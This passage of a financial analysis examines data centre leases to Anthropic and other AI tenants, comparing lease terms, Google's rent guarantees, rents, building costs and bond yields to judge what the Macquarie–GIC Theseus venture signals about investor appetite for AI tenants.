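| Beacon Point, Texas | Hut 8 | Unnamed company with a high credit rating | About 350 MW | 15 years | Tenant's own credit | At least $9.8 billion of rent |
| CDC campuses, Australia | Infratil and others | Unnamed US company with a high credit rating | 555 MW | 30 years, including renewals | Tenant's own credit | – |
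| El Paso, Texas | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta | 1,000 MW | – | – | $14 billion venture |
| Theseus | Macquarie-managed funds and GIC | Anthropic | – | "Long-term" | – | – |

TeraWulf (2026) announced the Kentucky lease on 6 July, and Riot Platforms (2026) announced the Rockdale lease on 10 August. The source for the Beacon Point lease is Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), but the lease's size is an estimate based on Hut 8's totals. By August, Hut 8 (2026) had 949 MW under contract for $26.6 billion of rent at its two AI campuses. Subtracting River Bend leaves 704 MW and $19.6 billion for Beacon Point, and that rent is exactly twice the value of the first lease there.

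Anthropic's first lease in Australia covers by far the largest site in the table, but the site is at an early stage. *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes it as farmland about 250 km from Brisbane. Anthropic would use the site for inference, or running finished models for customers. Zerra DC, a Singapore-based developer that belongs to the investment firm AGP, expects the first capacity in 2027. It applied for planning permission only in August 2026, for four buildings totalling 1,440 MW, two-thirds of the capacity that Reuters reported.

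Apart from Theseus, Anthropic's landlords in the table are former bitcoin miners and a private developer. The other infrastructure investors, Infratil and BlackRock's funds, have tenants with strong credit. Theseus is unusual among these deals because Macquarie's clients and GIC would supply equity for buildings that depend on an AI company for their rent. However, eight deals are too few to prove a rule, and institutions have also bought bonds that finance Anthropic's buildings.

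### Similar leases, different guarantees

The leases have become fairly standard. They run for 15 or 20 years, the tenant can usually extend them, and the landlord provides the building without the chips. In Kentucky, for example, Anthropic will fund about $10 billion of computing equipment, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, and TeraWulf will pay for the building.

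Lenders can repeat these deals too. Hut 8 sold bonds for River Bend in April and for Beacon Point in June. Both sets mature in 2042 and have the same basic structure, so an investor who had studied the first would have needed much less work to understand the second.

The advertised length of a lease can overstate the customer's commitment. Scoop's *CDC Signs 555MW Data Centre Contract With US Customer* describes a 30-year contract, but up to 20 of those years are renewals, so the customer may have committed to only ten. Leases to cloud companies can be even shorter, such as Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion.

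Guarantees vary much more, and they matter most when the tenant is an AI company. At River Bend, Google's guarantee covers the rent and the running costs the tenant must reimburse, according to King & Spalding, a law firm that worked on the project. Google's guarantee in Kentucky starts later and ends early. It takes effect for each lease only when the last data hall under that lease is ready, so TeraWulf and its lenders bear the construction risk, as Moadel (2026) points out in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*.

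Google's guarantee ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects this in 2028, according to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The last halls should also open in the first half of 2028. If both forecasts are right, the guarantee could begin and end in the same year. TeraWulf would then depend on Anthropic's own credit for about 19 years, unless the guarantee returned after a downgrade.

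That might be acceptable, since a company with a strong rating rarely defaults soon afterwards. But a rating reflects Anthropic's credit at one moment, and the lease runs until the late 2040s. An investor comparing River Bend with Kentucky would see Google's name on both and could easily miss the difference.

Google also charges for its support in different ways. At Lake Mariner, another TeraWulf site, it received warrants giving it the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf at a nominal price. In Kentucky, Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google for its guarantee instead.

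### What rents and building costs show

If landlords earned more for taking the risk of an AI tenant, rents should be higher. The next table compares four of the leases and estimates their first-year figures, again assuming that rent and running costs rise by 3% a year.

| Site | Average rent per kW a month | First-year rent per kW a month | First-year net operating income per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
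| Rockdale | $199 | $148 | $1.4 million to $1.6 million |
| Hawesville | $197 | $147 | – |
| River Bend | $159 | $128 | $1.5 million |
| Beacon Point | $155 | $125 | $1.5 million |

Anthropic seems to pay nearly a fifth more at Rockdale and Hawesville than the highly rated tenant pays at Beacon Point. But at Rockdale the landlord, Riot Platforms, pays more of the running costs. Riot expects to keep an average of $365 million to $411 million a year after paying them, and on that basis the difference largely disappears.

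These landlords therefore appear to earn no clear premium for having Anthropic as a tenant, although differences in the sites' location and design could hide a small one. The most likely explanation is that the landlords have passed the risk to somebody else, or expect to. Google guarantees River Bend and will guarantee Hawesville, and Riot was still arranging a guarantee when it announced its lease. Anthropic probably pays extra for its weaker credit, but some of that goes to the guarantor. If Theseus has no guarantor, its owners should expect a higher rent than any of these landlords receive.

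Building costs are harder to compare. For the first four buildings at Western Downs, Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* gives a cost of A$31.9 billion, or A$22 million per megawatt, while w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026) gives A$14.5 billion, or A$10 million per megawatt. The higher figure may include some of the computing equipment. In Kentucky, including the equipment would raise the cost from about $4 billion to $14 billion.

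The Kentucky estimates have also risen. By November TeraWulf expected to spend $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion, about $500 million more than it had told the state. It now plans to raise about $5 billion of debt and add $1 billion of its own money. Some of this probably covers interest during construction and cash reserves, so the cost of the building may have risen by less than 40%, but the owner has to fund the whole amount. If TeraWulf keeps 85% of the rent, its first-year income would be about $600 million. That is a 10% yield on a cost of $6 billion, compared with 14% on $4.25 billion, the midpoint of the November estimate.

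Sale prices would settle many of these questions, but single large data centres are rarely sold. In July, TeraWulf sold its 50.1% share of a 168 MW site at Abernathy, Texas, to a group led by Fluidstack, its partner in the project. TeraWulf described the price only as a premium to the roughly $450 million it had invested. Fluidstack already knew the site and wanted to run it, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay.

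### What lenders charge for the risk

Bond yields are the clearest prices available. The table also includes some company and chip debt to show how much yields depend on who has promised to pay.

| Debt | Date in 2026 | Who pays or guarantees | Interest rate or yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend bonds, $3.25 billion | April | Fluidstack, with Google's guarantee | 6.192% |
| Meridian Arc bonds, $5.7 billion | By mid-year | Fluidstack as tenant | 6.25% |
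| Beacon Point bonds, $4.25 billion | June | Highly rated tenant | 6.129% |
| Senior loans for Anthropic's chips | – | Anthropic, largely guaranteed by Broadcom | 5.75% |
| Junior loans for Anthropic's chips | – | Anthropic alone | About 8.5% |
| CoreWeave bonds | June | CoreWeave | 9.675% |
| The same CoreWeave bonds | October | CoreWeave | About 15% |

The two Hut 8 bonds give the best comparison between tenants because they have the same owner and similar terms, and were sold less than six weeks apart. S&P and Fitch rated the River Bend bonds BBB−, the lowest investment grade, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026). Moody's rated the Beacon Point bonds Baa2, which is one step higher.

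Bond investors measure risk by the spread, the extra yield over safe government bonds. Hut 8 reported that the spread on the Beacon Point bonds was 0.20 percentage points lower. The interest rates differ by only 0.06 points because market rates rose in between. On the $840 million loan in the 100 MW example, 0.20 points would save the owners about $1.7 million a year. Lenders evidently saw little difference between a highly rated tenant and an AI tenant with Google behind it.

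Lenders charge far more when they rely on Anthropic alone, as the two chip loans in the table show. An unguaranteed Theseus loan would almost certainly cost more than 6.2%, but it might cost less than 8.5%, because the junior chip lenders also rank behind the senior ones and chips lose value faster than buildings.

Owners of finished data centres can also sell bonds backed by the rent, known as securitisations. Investors in these bonds take no construction risk, so for the same tenant they should accept a lower yield than buyers of a construction bond. Theseus would have to finish and lease a site before it could borrow this way.

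Lenders became more demanding in the second half of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had to offer a large price concession to sell bonds in August, according to *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Fund managers told Reuters they did not expect the big cloud companies to default, but were worried about how much more debt was coming. Goldman Sachs expects those companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026.

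Prices moved much more for CoreWeave, a weaker borrower. It sold bonds in June at 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). If the bonds had five years to run, investors who bought them at face value would have lost about 18% on paper in four months. The rise shows how quickly lenders can lose confidence in a company that depends on AI, but CoreWeave's yield is a poor guide to the cost of a loan on a leased building, because the company owed $35.6 billion at the end of June and owns equipment that ages quickly.

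TeraWulf's planned $5 billion bond sale is the first big debt deal linked to Anthropic since its listing. On 4 December, TeraWulf was expected to start selling the bonds within days, but they had no price or rating yet. It plans to sell them as high-yield bonds, the riskier part of the market, even though Google will guarantee the rent for a time. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said the company's first project bond yielded about 7%. At that rate, interest would take $350 million of the roughly $600 million that TeraWulf might keep in its first full year. At 9%, interest would take $450 million, leaving 40% less cash for the owners.

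### Whether the return differs from other AI investments

An investor adds a new asset class partly to avoid losing money on everything at once. Rent that Google guarantees is much like interest on a Google bond, and rent that depends on Anthropic alone is much like interest on Anthropic's debt. A fund could buy either kind of debt without owning a data centre, but the debt would not give it the gain from construction or the value of land with a power connection.

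These parts are a reason to own data centres. Power is scarce for reasons largely unrelated to any one tenant, such as slow grid connections and local opposition. But a fall in demand for AI would make these parts less valuable too, and both gains are largest when AI companies are competing for space.

Data centre developers' share prices give some evidence, though they swing more than a building's value would. On 4 November, Cipher Digital fell 18% and IREN fell 9%, while TeraWulf fell only 4% on the day it disclosed Google's guarantee for Kentucky. Moadel suggests that Google's support may have protected TeraWulf. But the governor-elect of Texas, where all of Cipher's and IREN's planned sites are, had pledged a moratorium on data centres, so the market may have been reacting partly to a local political risk that a fund could reduce by building in several states.

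Google has guaranteed $44 billion of rent on other companies' buildings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*. A pension fund that already owns Alphabet's shares and bonds increases its exposure to the company if it also buys a data centre with Google's guarantee. Bond managers are already rethinking how much they will hold in any one AI-related company.

Landlords that lease data centres to cloud companies are somewhat less likely to lose the rent and the value of the site at the same time, because these tenants have other income.

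### Who is buying, selling and holding back

Large investors have traded whole data centre companies. When Macquarie's funds sold Aligned, a data centre company, the buyers included Temasek and the Kuwait Investment Authority, according to IPE Real Assets. Temasek, like GIC, is a Singaporean state investor, and it was buying Aligned less than a year before GIC became Macquarie's partner in Theseus. GIC and ADIA, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, have also put $1.6 billion into Vantage's Asia-Pacific business, partly to buy a campus in Malaysia.

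These investors bought platforms with many sites and several customers. The market for a single building leased to one AI company is much smaller, so an owner that needed to sell quickly might find only a few bidders.

The investors who sold had reasons other than wanting to avoid AI tenants. Macquarie earns its largest fees from sales like that of Aligned. TeraWulf wanted to own its sites outright, deal directly with its customers and simplify its accounts. It sold Abernathy on the same day it announced its lease to Anthropic, and planned to put the money into other AI data centres.

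Bond managers have shown the clearest reluctance. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory told Reuters that his firm was "very selective" about the debt of big cloud companies because much more of it was coming and the return on the companies' spending was hard to see. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said that buyers were looking for opportunities "ex-hyperscaler", meaning outside the big cloud companies, such as bonds that finance takeovers of drug companies and insurers. Both were talking about borrowers with much stronger credit than Anthropic. If their funds are close to their limits on AI debt, a Theseus bond would have to pay much more interest to attract them.

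By contrast, Infratil, a New Zealand infrastructure investor that part-owns CDC, is seeking growth with a safer kind of tenant. CDC's contract is the largest data centre contract in Australia's history, equal to about 40% of the country's operating data centre capacity in 2025. Infratil (2026) told investors that the Baa2 rating on CDC's Australian business gives it access to large global debt markets. A landlord with several customers and its own credit rating can borrow without asking its tenant to find a guarantor.

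Funds that turn down a data centre rarely announce it, so the public record makes investors look keener than they are. But Blackstone, despite owning shares in Anthropic, told investors that the company might not get an investment-grade credit rating straight after listing, according to Faisal.

### No record through an AI downturn

Data centre companies struggled in the dotcom crash. Exodus, one of the largest operators at the time, went bankrupt in 2001 after building far more space than its internet customers needed. Equinix, now one of the world's biggest data centre companies, needed a rescue in 2002 from a group that included a Temasek company. The industry did much better in the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, when businesses were moving more of their work online.

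That history is moderately encouraging for landlords of cloud companies, which have kept growing through recessions, but it is much less useful for landlords of AI companies. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and most of its long leases are for buildings that are not finished. Investors lost some confidence in AI debt in the autumn of 2026, but data centre space was still scarce and Anthropic was still short of computing power. No large landlord has yet had to find a new tenant for a big AI building after demand has fallen, which would be the best test of what these buildings are worth.

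### Two ways to read the investors' decision

Theseus could mean that cautious, long-term investors have accepted AI companies as tenants. GIC and Macquarie publicly backed a platform whose main tenant had no credit rating from the three largest agencies, and they announced no guarantor. The Kentucky lease also suggests this, since TeraWulf and its lenders are preparing for a time when they will have only Anthropic's promise to rely on.

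It could also mean much less. Macquarie and GIC already invested in data centres, so Theseus did not bring new money into the field. GIC also has reasons to help Anthropic, since it owns shares in the company and in May backed a new firm that Anthropic set up with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to help businesses use Claude (GIC, 2026).

An invented example shows how owning Anthropic shares could affect GIC's judgement of a data centre deal. If GIC owned 1% of Anthropic, its stake would have been worth about $15 billion at the listing price. If a new 100 MW building then made Anthropic 0.1% more valuable, GIC's shares would gain $15 million, or about 8% of the $180 million it would contribute for half the building's equity. GIC could therefore reasonably accept a lower rent than a pension fund with no Anthropic shares. But the two investments could also fail together, which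 is a reason to ask for a higher rent. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

Macquarie's decision is better evidence than GIC's of what other infrastructure investors might do, because Macquarie is not known to have a large stake in Anthropic. But after selling Aligned, Macquarie needed new projects more than most investors did.

The lack of figures also favours the more modest reading. Macquarie gave an amount, a timetable and a capacity target when it announced its South Korean venture, and GIC and ADIA published the size of their investment in Vantage. Theseus's partners gave none of these, and The Next Web noted that their release quoted no executives. Commercial secrecy may explain part of this, since Anthropic was negotiating with other landlords and preparing to go public. The simpler explanation is that the partners had agreed to look for sites together but had not yet decided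 how much to spend.

The evidence available in December 2026 favours the second reading. The investors' promise of equity commits them to little until there is a site, and they may still be able to turn down any site. In the comparable deals whose terms are public, lenders have relied heavily on Google or on a tenant with strong credit. Macquarie and GIC have shown they are willing to consider Anthropic as a tenant, which is a real change for investors of this kind. It is not yet known whether they will accept it without a guarantor, or at what rent.
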